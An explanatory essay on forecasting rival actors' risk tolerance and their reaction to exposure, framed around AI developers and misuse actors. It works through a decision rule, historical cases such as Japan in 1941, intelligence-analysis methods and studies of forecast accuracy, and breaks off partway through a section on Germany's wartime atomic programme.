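# How AI developers and governments model rival actors' risk tolerance and response to disclosure

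## The decision that assessors try to predict

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that oversee or compete with them, regularly have to forecast what others will do. A company considering whether to delay a risky model wants to know whether its competitors would delay theirs. A security team that has caught a hacking group misusing its chatbot has to guess whether the group will give up once the team publishes its findings. An intelligence agency that suspects a foreign weapons programme has to make a similar guess. The assessor (the company, agency or researcher making the forecast) usually has little evidence about how much danger the other party will accept or how it will react when its secret comes out. Historians, political scientists and computer-security analysts worked on both questions long before AI companies did.

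### Capability, intention and risk tolerance

An actor's capability is what it can do, its intention is what it wants, and its risk tolerance is how large a chance of loss it accepts in pursuit of a given gain. A criminal group may have the skill to break into hospital networks and want to extort hospitals, but whether it goes ahead still depends on whether its members will accept, say, a one-in-ten chance of prison for a ransom of a given size. Assessors often treat risk tolerance as part of intention. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, a paper by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart from the American research organisation MITRE, describes an adversary by its level of capability, intent and targeting, so the adversary's willingness to risk being caught has to fit under intent.

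AI companies worry about two groups of actors. A rival developer is a competing company or state that builds advanced AI, such as a laboratory that expects its main competitor to release a stronger model next month and is deciding whether to cut short its own safety tests. A misuse actor is a person, group or state that uses someone else's AI model to cause harm or break the model's terms of use, such as a fraud ring that writes its scam messages with a commercial chatbot. The laboratory owns its tools, does most of its business in the open and gives up its market position if it stops. The fraud ring works in hiding and depends on access that the provider can cut off, though it can often open a new account or switch to another company's model, which analysts call displacement.

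In this field, "disclosure" can mean three different events. Exposure is the publication or discovery of an activity that an actor wanted to hide, as when a security company reports on a hacking group's servers. It may come with public attribution, the naming of the actor held responsible. A leak of plans or technology gives know-how to people who lacked it. For example, the theft of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be a leak. An announcement is an actor's own publication of its capabilities, dangers or incidents, such as a company's statement that its new model can find flaws in widely used software.

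One publication can be two of these at once, because a report that exposes one group may also serve as a leak to others. In *What happens when we unmask the hackers?*, Naumaan, writing as an analyst at the defence company BAE Systems, warns that once a group's methods are public, other groups can copy them. Her example is a technique that the hacking group known as Dragonfly devised and Middle Eastern groups later used.

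### The decision rule

Suppose an actor is running an activity that it would rather keep hidden, and has to choose between continuing and stopping. Let p be the chance that the activity succeeds, V the value of success and c the cost of carrying on. Let q be the chance of exposure, L the loss that exposure would bring, and U what stopping is worth. The actor continues if

pV − c − qL > U

The left side is the average result of continuing: the gain weighted by its probability, less the cost, less the loss weighted by its probability. To find how much danger of exposure the actor will bear, move U to the left and qL to the right, which gives pV − c − U > qL, and divide by L. The actor continues as long as q lies below

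q* = (pV − c − U) / L

This q* is the highest chance of exposure the actor will tolerate. Suppose p = 0.4, V = 100, c = 10, L = 60 and U = 0, in whatever unit the actor uses for gains and losses. The expected gain is then 40, or 30 after subtracting c, so q* is 30/60, or 0.5. The actor carries on if the chance of exposure is below 0.5 and stops if it is above.

If stopping means a loss of 30, because the actor has debts to pay or a patron to satisfy, then U = −30. The numerator rises to 60 and q* to 1, so only certain exposure will stop the actor. If U is 0 but L falls to 20, as for a group operating from a country whose police will not pursue it, then q* is 1.5. Since no probability exceeds 1, exposure never deters this actor. Even if it knows it will be found out, it gains 30 and loses 20, which leaves it better off than stopping.

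The rule is a simplification. It assumes the actor keeps the value of success even if it is exposed, so where exposure would wreck the project, the lost value belongs in L. It also describes a single choice, while real actors choose again after each exposure, when they have already suffered part of the loss. An actor whose reputation is already damaged has less to lose from another report. If a first report has taken away 40 of the 60 the actor had to lose, L falls to 20 and, with everything else unchanged, q* rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Usually other things do change, because defenders read the report too. If they cut the chance of success to 0.25 and raise the cost to 15, the numerator falls to 10 and q* returns to 0.5.

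The three kinds of disclosure affect the rule in different ways. Exposure imposes the loss L on the actor whose secret comes out. A leak raises p or lowers c for anyone who obtains the material. An announcement changes other actors' estimates, which can make them more or less willing to proceed. A rival developer that learns it is behind may decide that stopping is worth less than it had thought, while one that learns of an unsuspected danger may raise its own estimate of L. Experiments on how people behave when they fall behind in a race offer evidence about which effect is stronger.

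### Possible responses to exposure

An exposed actor has more choices than going on or giving up:

- It can stop, if the chance of further exposure now exceeds q*.
- It can pause, if it expects the attention to fade and q to fall again.
- It can change its methods, paying a higher c to bring q down. Displacement to another tool, account or target belongs here.
- It can carry on unchanged, if q was never near its limit or exposure turned out to cost little.
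- It can retaliate against whoever published, out of anger or to make the next publisher think twice.
- It can speed up, if it expects defenders to close the opening soon and wants the gain before they do.

An actor can often do better by changing its methods than by either continuing as before or stopping. Suppose a report raises the chance of another exposure, q, to 0.6 for the actor with a q* of 0.5. Continuing as before now yields 30 − 36 = −6, which is worse than stopping. But if spending a further 5 on new servers and software lowers q to 0.3, continuing yields 30 − 5 − 18 = 7, so the actor continues.

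Naumaan similarly sorts hackers' reactions into going quiet, changing their operations, getting angry and continuing as before. She adds that outsiders cannot know what caused a reaction without asking the attackers. Assessors also cannot always tell which reaction they are seeing. A group that has paused looks the same for months as one that has stopped, and analysts think that the members of one operation exposed in 2014 returned the next year as a different group. The evidence for how often each response occurs is the record of exposed hacking and weapons programmes.

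### Bold, cornered or barely hurt

Suppose an assessor sees several groups carry on although each faces an 80 per cent chance of exposure. The rule allows at least three descriptions of this behaviour besides recklessness. The table compares them with the ordinary actor in the first example, who would have stopped. In every row, p = 0.4, V = 100 and c = 10.

| Actor | Loss if exposed, L | Value of stopping, U | q* | At q = 0.8 |
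|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | stops |
| Cornered | 60 | −30 | 1 | continues |
| Barely hurt | 30 | 0 | 1 | continues |
| Bold | 60, which it counts as 30 | 0 | 1 | continues |

A fourth possibility is that the actor is simply misinformed. An ordinary actor that believes q to be 0.2 will also carry on.

An assessor cannot tell these cases apart from persistence alone, and the difference matters for policy. A tolerable way out, one that raises U from −30 to 0, stops the cornered actor but has no effect on the other two. Denial means making the action fail or require more resources. If defenders halve the chance of success to 0.2, q* falls to about 0.67 for the cornered actor and 0.33 for the barely hurt and the bold, so all three stop at 0.8. This is one reason to prefer denial when the assessor does not know which kind of actor it faces. However, denial uses the defender's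 resources every time, while the threat of exposure uses few where it works.

The last two persistent rows of the table contain the same numbers once the actor has done its own weighing, which points to a difficulty in the idea of risk tolerance itself. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that people are risk-averse or risk-seeking only relative to some standard. Economists have a standard for money, by which a risk-neutral person is indifferent between a gamble and its average payout in cash. The outcomes of a war or a treaty have no such cash value. An analyst can infer how much a leader values them, but those values (utilities, in economics) already include the leader's attitude to risk. O'Neill describes an exam question that students reliably get wrong, which asks whether a risk-averse person would take a sure outcome with a utility of 100 or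 a gamble with an expected utility of 100. Students choose the sure outcome, but the correct answer is that she is indifferent.

Even when outcomes can be measured in numbers, whether someone counts as risk-seeking or risk-averse can depend on which number is used. O'Neill describes an investor who invests $10,000 for ten years at an interest rate i and values the rate as i to the power 3/2. If he is offered an even chance of 10 or 20 per cent, he values the gamble as much as a sure 15.4 per cent. That is above the average of 15 per cent, so he is risk-seeking about interest rates. But a sure 15.4 per cent grows to about $41,900, which is less than the gamble's average outcome of about $43,900, so the same preference is risk-averse when measured in dollars.

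O'Neill also suspects that hindsight biases the case studies. The decisions that scholars call "risky" are mostly ones that the leaders later regretted. An analyst may pick Kennedy's failed landing at the Bay of Pigs and pass over his blockade of Cuba, which worked. O'Neill proposes making comparisons instead. An assessor who cannot say that a leader is risk-seeking in absolute terms may still be able to show that the leader is more risk-seeking than another in a matching situation, or has become more so over time. This is a modest but usable standard for anyone watching rival developers, provided the situations match. A competitor close to bankruptcy is not in the same situation as one with years of money in the bank.

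### Risk-taking under loss

Much of the literature on daring decisions concerns actors who are already losing. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put forward in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the situation they are used to, and give little thought to their total wealth or security. Losses weigh more than gains of equal size, but each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. This can make a gamble more appealing than a sure loss, even when the average loss is the same. If felt pain grew with the square root of the loss, a sure loss of 50 would feel like 7.1, while an even chance of losing 100 or nothing would feel like half of 10, or 5, so the person would gamble. With gains, the same arithmetic favours the sure thing, so the theory predicts caution from people who are ahead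 and daring from people who are behind. McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* applies the theory to four cases in American foreign policy, with leaders who face losses as the likelier risk-takers.

This differs from being cornered in the table's sense. A cornered actor weighs its options as calmly as any other and continues because stopping is bad. Under prospect theory, a person takes gambles that are no better on average than the alternative, or somewhat worse, because a sure loss is hard to accept. The prediction then depends heavily on the person's reference point, which the assessor cannot see. A company that has slipped from first place to third may regard third place as a loss long after outsiders see it as normal.

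Gambling for resurrection can be explained without psychology. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats war as a problem between a public and a leader who acts for it and knows more than it does. Suppose a war is going badly, and the leader will lose office if he ends it now, a personal loss of 60. If he fights on, he has a one in ten chance of a victory that saves him, and otherwise he still loses office. His average result from fighting on is −54, which is better than −60. For the country, victory is worth 100 and further fighting costs 30, so the average result is 10 − 30 = −20, and it would do better to stop. The leader gambles because his own loss can't get any bigger, while other people bear the further losses. An assessor who carefully works out a state's or a company's interests can therefore still get the forecast wrong if the person who decides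 has different values of L and U from the organisation.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States is the standard puzzle for theories of this sort. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and Japan's leaders knew it. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, and officials turned the freeze into a complete oil embargo. Record (2009) reports in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, a study for the US Army War College, that Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States, and had enough in stock for 18 to 24 months of normal use.

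Japan's leaders expected little from a long war. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had oil for a year and a half of fighting and that he doubted a "sweeping victory" in that time. According to Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, Nagano advised giving up the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching a settlement. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had promised to run wild for six months or a year, but no longer. According to a paper for the conference of 6 September, American surrender was close to impossible, and Japan's hope was that early successes would change American opinion.

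The embargo made waiting more dangerous for Japan. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the economic planning board, expected the blockade to cause collapse within two years. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, warned that ships would stop moving and Japan would become a third-class nation. The navy's position was also expected to weaken. Its tonnage was 70 per cent of the American total in late 1941, and Japanese planners projected that it would fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Washington would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, which these men believed would end the empire. By September Nagano himself was arguing that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so must fight.

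Nagano's argument fits the decision rule if q is the chance of defeat, 1 − p, and L is the loss from defeat. If submission is as ruinous as defeat, then U = −L. The condition for war becomes pV − c − (1 − p)L > −L, which simplifies to p(V + L) > c. With V and L both at 100 and c at 10, any chance of success above 5 per cent is enough. The figures are invented, but they show how a government that knows it will probably lose can still choose war without being risk-seeking.

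Scholars disagree on whether that is the whole explanation. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, argues that a rational decision-maker could not have made this choice, and uses prospect theory to explain that after a decade of conquest in China the army could not accept withdrawal and war was inevitable. Record, however, cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who finds in the records a long and agonised debate between two repugnant options and judges the decision rational by the usual definition. Both accounts rely heavily on the calculation of U. Kobayashi adds that U was so low because the army compared every settlement with an empire it already regarded as its own.

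Two facts don't fit neatly with either account. The conference of 2 July resolved to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and America, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, so the embargo hardened Japan's existing acceptance of that risk. The army, whose officers dominated the government, also never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. Many leaders believed that Japanese spirit would outlast Americans, whom they saw as soft and divided, so some of Japan's daring came from wishful thinking about p.

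American officials had most of this information and drew opposite conclusions from it. Dean Acheson, the assistant secretary of state who helped to make the embargo total, reasoned that "no rational Japanese could believe" an attack would end in anything but disaster. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, warned a month before Pearl Harbor that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign pressure. Roosevelt had said in October 1940 that cutting off the oil would drive Japan into the Dutch East Indies. Acheson's view of how a war would end was close to Nagano's, but he misjudged how much Tokyo valued peace.

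## How analysts infer a rival's intentions

Grew had been ambassador in Tokyo for nine years when he sent his warning, while Acheson was in Washington reasoning about what a sensible government would do. Neither could observe how much Japan's leaders thought they would lose by defeat or submission. Anyone judging a rival's risk tolerance has the same problem and must rely on evidence that is mostly about other things.

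### From evidence to estimate

The table matches the main kinds of evidence to the terms of the decision rule: the chance of success p, its value V, the cost c, the chance of exposure q, the loss from exposure L, and the value of stopping U.

| Evidence | What it mostly bears on | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages | Officials' fears, plans and beliefs about q, L and U | The sender may not know what the leaders have decided |
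| Human sources | Motives and quarrels among those who decide: V, L, U | The source may lie, guess or pass on gossip |
| Military inventories | Strength and expense: p and c | Almost no bearing on willingness to lose |
| Public statements | The aims a leader wants others to believe in | Cheap to make, so bluffers make them too |
| Past behaviour | The outcome of the whole calculation | Bold, cornered and barely hurt actors can behave alike |

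Inventories are the easiest of these to collect, because armies sit in known garrisons and have to exercise periodically. An analyst can estimate p and c by counting a navy's submarines, but two governments with identical fleets may differ greatly in how much loss they would accept. Past behaviour is more direct evidence of risk tolerance, but it shows only the combined effect of risk tolerance and the other factors behind a decision.

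Intercepts and human sources can reveal the separate terms if they come from the right people. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, describes American intelligence coverage of Japan as relying almost exclusively on signals. In 1941 codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic traffic, but Tokyo had not told its envoys in Washington about the attack, so their messages did not mention it.

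American analysts express the resulting judgement as a probability and a level of confidence. An official standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties words to probability ranges: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 and "very likely" 80 to 95. Analysts then rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. For example, an analyst might judge, with low confidence, that a hacking unit is likely to change its methods after exposure. One good intercept could change that estimate considerably, but it should have little effect if the estimate rests on a long record of similar conduct.

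Dhami and Careless (2021), in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*, cite earlier research showing that, in practice, analysts do not routinely follow a logical sequence of steps.

### What leaders notice and what their analysts count

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which kinds of evidence observers use to judge an adversary's intentions. For an article, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), and a book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She sorts beliefs about an adversary into three types. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power. An opportunistic state would like more power but will not pursue it when the likely losses look high. A status quo state wants to keep what it has. The first two types differ partly in risk tolerance,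 since the distinction depends on how a state responds when the likely losses grow.

Two established theories predict how observers infer a rival's intentions. Under the capabilities thesis, they look at changes in military strength. Under the behaviour thesis, they look for actions that a state with hostile plans would find harder to take than a peaceful one, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or signing a binding treaty. Yarhi-Milo's "selective attention" thesis is that leaders and intelligence services rely on different evidence. Leaders give weight to information that is vivid or fits their prior beliefs, especially their impressions from meeting the other side. Intelligence services infer intentions from weapons because they spend most of their effort tracking them.

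Her first case is the collapse of détente under Jimmy Carter. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of military capabilities. Brzezinski decided that Moscow's interventions in Africa were part of a larger design, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw them as "targets of opportunity". Carter sided with neither until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which he said had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything before it. The invasion was costly, as the behaviour thesis requires, but it was also a personal affront to Carter, who had asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at their Vienna summit to stop intervening in Africa, according to Global Policy's *Book Review* of *Knowing the Adversary*. Vance called the invasion an aberration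 with a mainly defensive motive.

Meanwhile the American intelligence agencies all took a different approach, inferring Soviet intentions from the balance of forces. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic, while the military agencies thought it was expansionist. Agencies that rated Soviet strength higher expected more aggression. George Tenet, a later director of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Yarhi-Milo adds that the estimates were sometimes circular, because analysts assumed certain intentions when projecting Soviet forces, then treated the projected forces as evidence of intentions.

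By the spring of 1988 Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet aims had changed. They cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms, and Reagan also cited his liking for Gorbachev after four summits. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had seen the same concessions but did not regard them as evidence of this. The intelligence agencies treated the reforms as tactics and did not revise their estimate of Soviet objectives until mid-1989.

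In Britain in the 1930s, personal impressions did far more harm. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed a man who could be relied upon once he had given his word, and he held that view until German troops entered Prague the following March. Britain's military chiefs, who were counting divisions, estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. War came more than two years earlier, in the autumn of 1939, when their attaché in Berlin had expected German efficiency to peak.

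Yarhi-Milo does not assess whether her observers judged correctly, which would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders privately intended. Her cases therefore cannot show whether impressions or weapons inventories are the better guide, and with hindsight each proved a poor guide at least once. All three cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals. The British case also only weakly supports her claim about intelligence services, as she acknowledges, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the military chiefs had less reason to look beyond weapons.

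Sebastian Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) raises a more basic objection, that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging its intentions. If so, the choice between Brzezinski's evidence and the CIA's matters little, because neither could justify much confidence. Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen disputed this in *Correspondence* (2015). Even if Rosato is right that confident conclusions are unjustified, an assessor deciding whether to publish a report on a hacking group needs far less certainty than that. Raising a probability estimate from 50 to 65 per cent may be enough to change the decision.

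### Misperception and repeated failure

Robert Jervis had already explained much of this disagreement in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People fit new information into what they already believe, which is often reasonable, because a single ambiguous report should not overturn a well-founded view. But the belief then appears to gain support from evidence that would have fitted the opposite belief equally well. In a later interview that Yarhi-Milo quotes, Jervis says that observers read even costly behaviour differently because some see a correlation where others see none. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract their people will take riots in a rival's capital as a warning of war, but a colleague without that theory will not.

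Jervis also argued that people tend to see another government as more centralised and deliberate than it is, and to overrate their own importance in its calculations. The first tendency may partly explain Brzezinski's "larger design". For the second, Yarhi-Milo cites Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, who think Carter exaggerated how far the invasion of Afghanistan was aimed at him. An AI company that sees a competitor's early release as a response to its own announcement could be making the same mistake. Analysts can also err by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another actor weighs gains and losses as they would. This contributed to the American misjudgement of Soviet plans for Cuba in 1962.

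Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that better methods cannot eliminate such errors. In the best-known failures, he wrote, the decision-makers who received the intelligence usually made the worst mistakes, and the people who collected it seldom did. Warnings normally arrive mixed with contrary signs, and each remedy creates its own problem. Leaders learn to ignore analysts who always report the worst case, and adding reviewers delays warnings on their way to the top.

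Some failures begin earlier, with the questions an agency chooses to ask. The National Institute for Public Policy points out that before September 2001 the American government had not asked for intelligence on the use of hijacked airliners as weapons, and that no service can cover every scenario. A leader's manner can also narrow the questions. Contributors to a 2018 roundtable from H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of scholars of diplomacy and security, discuss how the authoritarian habits of Stalin and the American general Douglas MacArthur started a cycle of misplaced confidence among their staffs.

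### Profiling leaders from their words

Analysts who cannot meet a leader can still study what he says. Operational code analysis infers a leader's beliefs about politics from his language. In the version Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young developed in the 1990s, a computer program finds the verbs in a speech, records whether the actor is the speaker or someone else, and sorts each verb into one of six classes ranging from punishing and threatening to promising and rewarding. Among the verbs a leader applies to others, the share that are cooperative minus the share that are hostile shows how friendly he thinks the world is. The same calculation for his own side shows the strategy he favours.

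One of the indices, called "risk orientation", measures how evenly the leader's own verbs are spread over the six classes, not risk tolerance itself. The theory is that a cautious leader hedges by mixing tactics. Scores run from 0 for cautious to 1 for risk-accepting. A leader whose verbs were 50 per cent appeals, 20 per cent threats, 20 per cent opposition and 10 per cent promises would score about 0.21. A leader with 80 per cent appeals and 20 per cent threats would score about 0.62, and so would count as the bigger risk-taker despite sounding milder.

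Leadership trait analysis, devised by the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, distrust of others, bias towards one's own group, and focus on tasks over relationships. To score distrust, for example, coders or software calculate the share of a leader's references to other people that express doubt about them. Hermann recommends using interviews, because speechwriters have less influence over spontaneous replies, and scoring at least 50 answers of 100 words or more. The analyst then compares the scores with those of other leaders. Hermann expects leaders who score high on both need for power and belief in their control over events to challenge constraints.

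To validate these methods, Hermann compared her profiles with the ratings of people who had dealt with the leaders and found close agreement. Jonathan Renshon's *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009) compares John F. Kennedy's speeches with his private remarks and finds that the two broadly match. These checks show only whether a profile describes the person. Testing whether a high score predicts that a leader will persist after exposure would require comparing scores with how leaders reacted to exposure. At best, profiles can support the kind of comparison that O'Neill recommended, such as between one leader's language this year and last.

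### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is the best-known attempt to discipline the step from evidence to judgement. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. Suppose a security company has named a state hacking unit, six weeks have passed, and an analyst wants to know whether the unit will stop. She proceeds as follows:

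1. She lists the possible answers: the unit stops, changes its methods, or carries on unchanged.
2. She lists the evidence, including the absence of things she would expect to see.
3. She draws a matrix and marks each item as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis.
4. She removes items that fit every hypothesis equally, because they cannot help her choose.
5. She adds up the inconsistent items and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest. Consistent items don't count.
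6. She checks how far the result depends on any one item.
7. She reports how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones she rejects.
8. She names future events that would change her mind.

| Evidence | Stops | Changes methods | Carries on unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its engineers can rebuild their tools quickly | C | C | C |
| Its government denies everything | C | C | C |
| In an intercept, a manager fears another scandal | C | C | I |
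| Its known servers have been silent since the report | C | C | I |
| An informant reports a budget cut | C | I | I |
| **Inconsistent items** | **0** | **1** | **3** |

The analyst drops the first two rows at step 4 because the unit's skill is evidence of capability, and skilled groups can stop as well as continue. The remaining rows favour stopping. At step 6 she notices that only the informant's report distinguishes stopping from changing methods, so she should go back and ask how he knows. For step 8 she might watch for new servers running code that resembles the old code.

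The method leaves out the base rate, which is how often each outcome happens in similar cases. Suppose only 5 per cent of comparable units have stopped after exposure, while 65 per cent have changed their methods and 30 per cent have carried on. Suppose also that the chances of seeing the three remaining items are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 if the unit is stopping, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 if it is changing its methods, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 if it is carrying on unchanged. If the items are independent, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies each base rate by the matching chances and rescales the results to add up to one. The unit then has a 69 per cent chance of having changed its methods and only a 30 per cent chance of having stopped. The numbers are invented, but the same reversal would occur whenever the base rates favoured a change of methods strongly enough, and the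 analyst could not detect it from the matrix.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, received a half-day of training in the method. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using the tribes' shares of the population and 12 pieces of evidence with stated probabilities. The correct answer was the most likely tribe, which had a 46 per cent probability under Bayes' theorem.

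Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Training changed how analysts worked. Twenty of the trained group considered how well each piece of evidence separated the hypotheses, compared with eight of the untrained, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusions were, compared with one. But only three of the trained group used the base rates, compared with 13 of the untrained. Just five followed the central rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

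Defenders of ACH can fairly reply that the trial tested the method as analysts use it after half a day's training, and that 25 people per group are too few to detect a modest benefit. Real problems are also messier than a task about tribes with printed percentages. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on neat data is unlikely to do better on murky data. That is plausible but not certain, because ACH is partly meant to make analysts think of hypotheses, and here the researchers supplied them.

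Other studies have mostly reached similar results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same analysts assigned to each tribe. Those who used ACH gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities. Accuracy improved when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to one and then averaged them across analysts. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability and again found no advantage for ACH. In another experiment, Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. An earlier study of 24 people by Paul Lehner and colleagues did find that ACH reduced bias, but only among participants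 without analytic experience.

Another problem with scoring items one at a time, raised in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), is that it discourages analysts from noticing that items depend on each other. In the example, the manager may fear a scandal because of the budget cut, in which case the analyst has counted one fact twice. ACH still leaves a record that a colleague can check and makes an analyst write down "changes methods" as a possibility, but it shouldn't supply the final probability.

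### Red teams and devil's advocates

Another approach is to assign people to disagree. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, and a red team thinks or acts as the adversary would. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's plan alone. The experiments mostly used students and business cases, so they are better evidence about the quality of argument than about predicting what a rival will do.

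An appointed critic also seems to be less useful than a sincere one. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a real dissenter with groups that included someone told to play one. Real dissent produced more original thinking, while the role-players tended to prompt people to find more reasons for their first opinion. Betts had earlier warned of a similar problem, that an official devil's advocate can become a ritual. Colleagues know that objecting is his job, so they hear him out and carry on as before.

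Two cases from intelligence history show the limits of formal dissent. In 1976 the CIA invited a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet strategy. The panel complained that the agency relied too much on weapons data and attributed American ideas to Soviet leaders, the same faults that Yarhi-Milo and Jervis describe. However, its members had been chosen for their hawkish views, and several of their claims about Soviet weapons proved exaggerated. Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, the subject of a book that Michael (2024) reviews in *Intelligence Supervision*. The unit still existed when Hamas launched its surprise attack in October 2023. That failure does not show how many others the unit prevented, but it does show that formal dissent can fail to correct a shared assumption.

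### How accurate the forecasts are

The best-known measurement of how accurate intelligence forecasts are is David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). They compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, each with a numerical probability, with what happened. The forecasts were very good at separating events that occurred from those that did not, which is called discrimination. They were also very well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80 per cent chance, for example, happened about 80 per cent of the time. The main fault was underconfidence, as analysts gave probabilities closer to 50 per cent than their skill warranted. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and underconfidence was greater on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy.

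Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a public tournament and found that rounding them into broad verbal categories made them less accurate. A unit that reports only "likely" instead of a probability therefore loses some of what its analysts know and the chance to correct their underconfidence later.

This good record does not transfer easily to judgements about intentions. Mandel and Barnes broke their results down by seniority, difficulty and importance, but did not score forecasts of intentions separately. This would be hard because outsiders can check only what a rival did. If a state does not attack, a forecast that it would not is scored as correct whether its leaders never wanted to, lacked the means, or were frightened off by a warning, even if the analyst misread the motive.

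A forecast such as "the unit will stop if exposed" is even harder to score, because it can be tested only if someone exposes the unit. An agency that expects exposure to fail may well decide not to publish. If so, the cases that get scored are mostly those in which someone thought exposure would work.

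## Four misjudged rivals, from the German bomb to Iraq

After a defeat or a crisis, historians can occasionally read a rival's secret files and compare what analysts believed with what the rival was doing. The Allies overestimated Germany's work on an atomic bomb in the Second World War, and the United States and its partners overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2003. Between those dates, American analysts underestimated how far the Soviet Union would go in Cuba, and Israeli analysts made a similar mistake about Egypt.

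### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler's Europe feared that Germany would also be the first to turn it into a weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning of extremely powerful new bombs. It noted that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech uranium mines, and that the son of a senior German diplomat worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were studying uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a kilogram or so of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. They thought no shelter would protect people from it, so the best reply was to have a similar bomb and threaten to use it.

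Nearly all of this evidence was about capability. Germany had uranium, a strong chemical industry and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best theoretical physicists alive. After invading Norway in April 1940, it also controlled the only large plant making heavy water, which some reactors use. The Allies knew much less about what German leaders had decided to do with these assets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wrote in his memoirs that without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume Germany's best scientists were building a bomb with the full backing of its government and industry.

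By then Germany had decided against it. In the winter of 1941–42 the German army's weapons office reviewed the uranium work, concluded that it could not affect the outcome of the war, and gave up control of the project. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer recalled in his memoirs that they asked for so little that he offered them more. By his account, he dropped the idea of a bomb by the autumn, after they told him to expect nothing for three or four years. Germany kept a small research programme aimed mainly at a reactor. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg held back out of conscience or misjudged the problem. In terms of the decision rule, Speer judged that p, the chance of a bomb before the war ended, was too low, and that c, the labour and materials it would take from the army in Russia, was too high.

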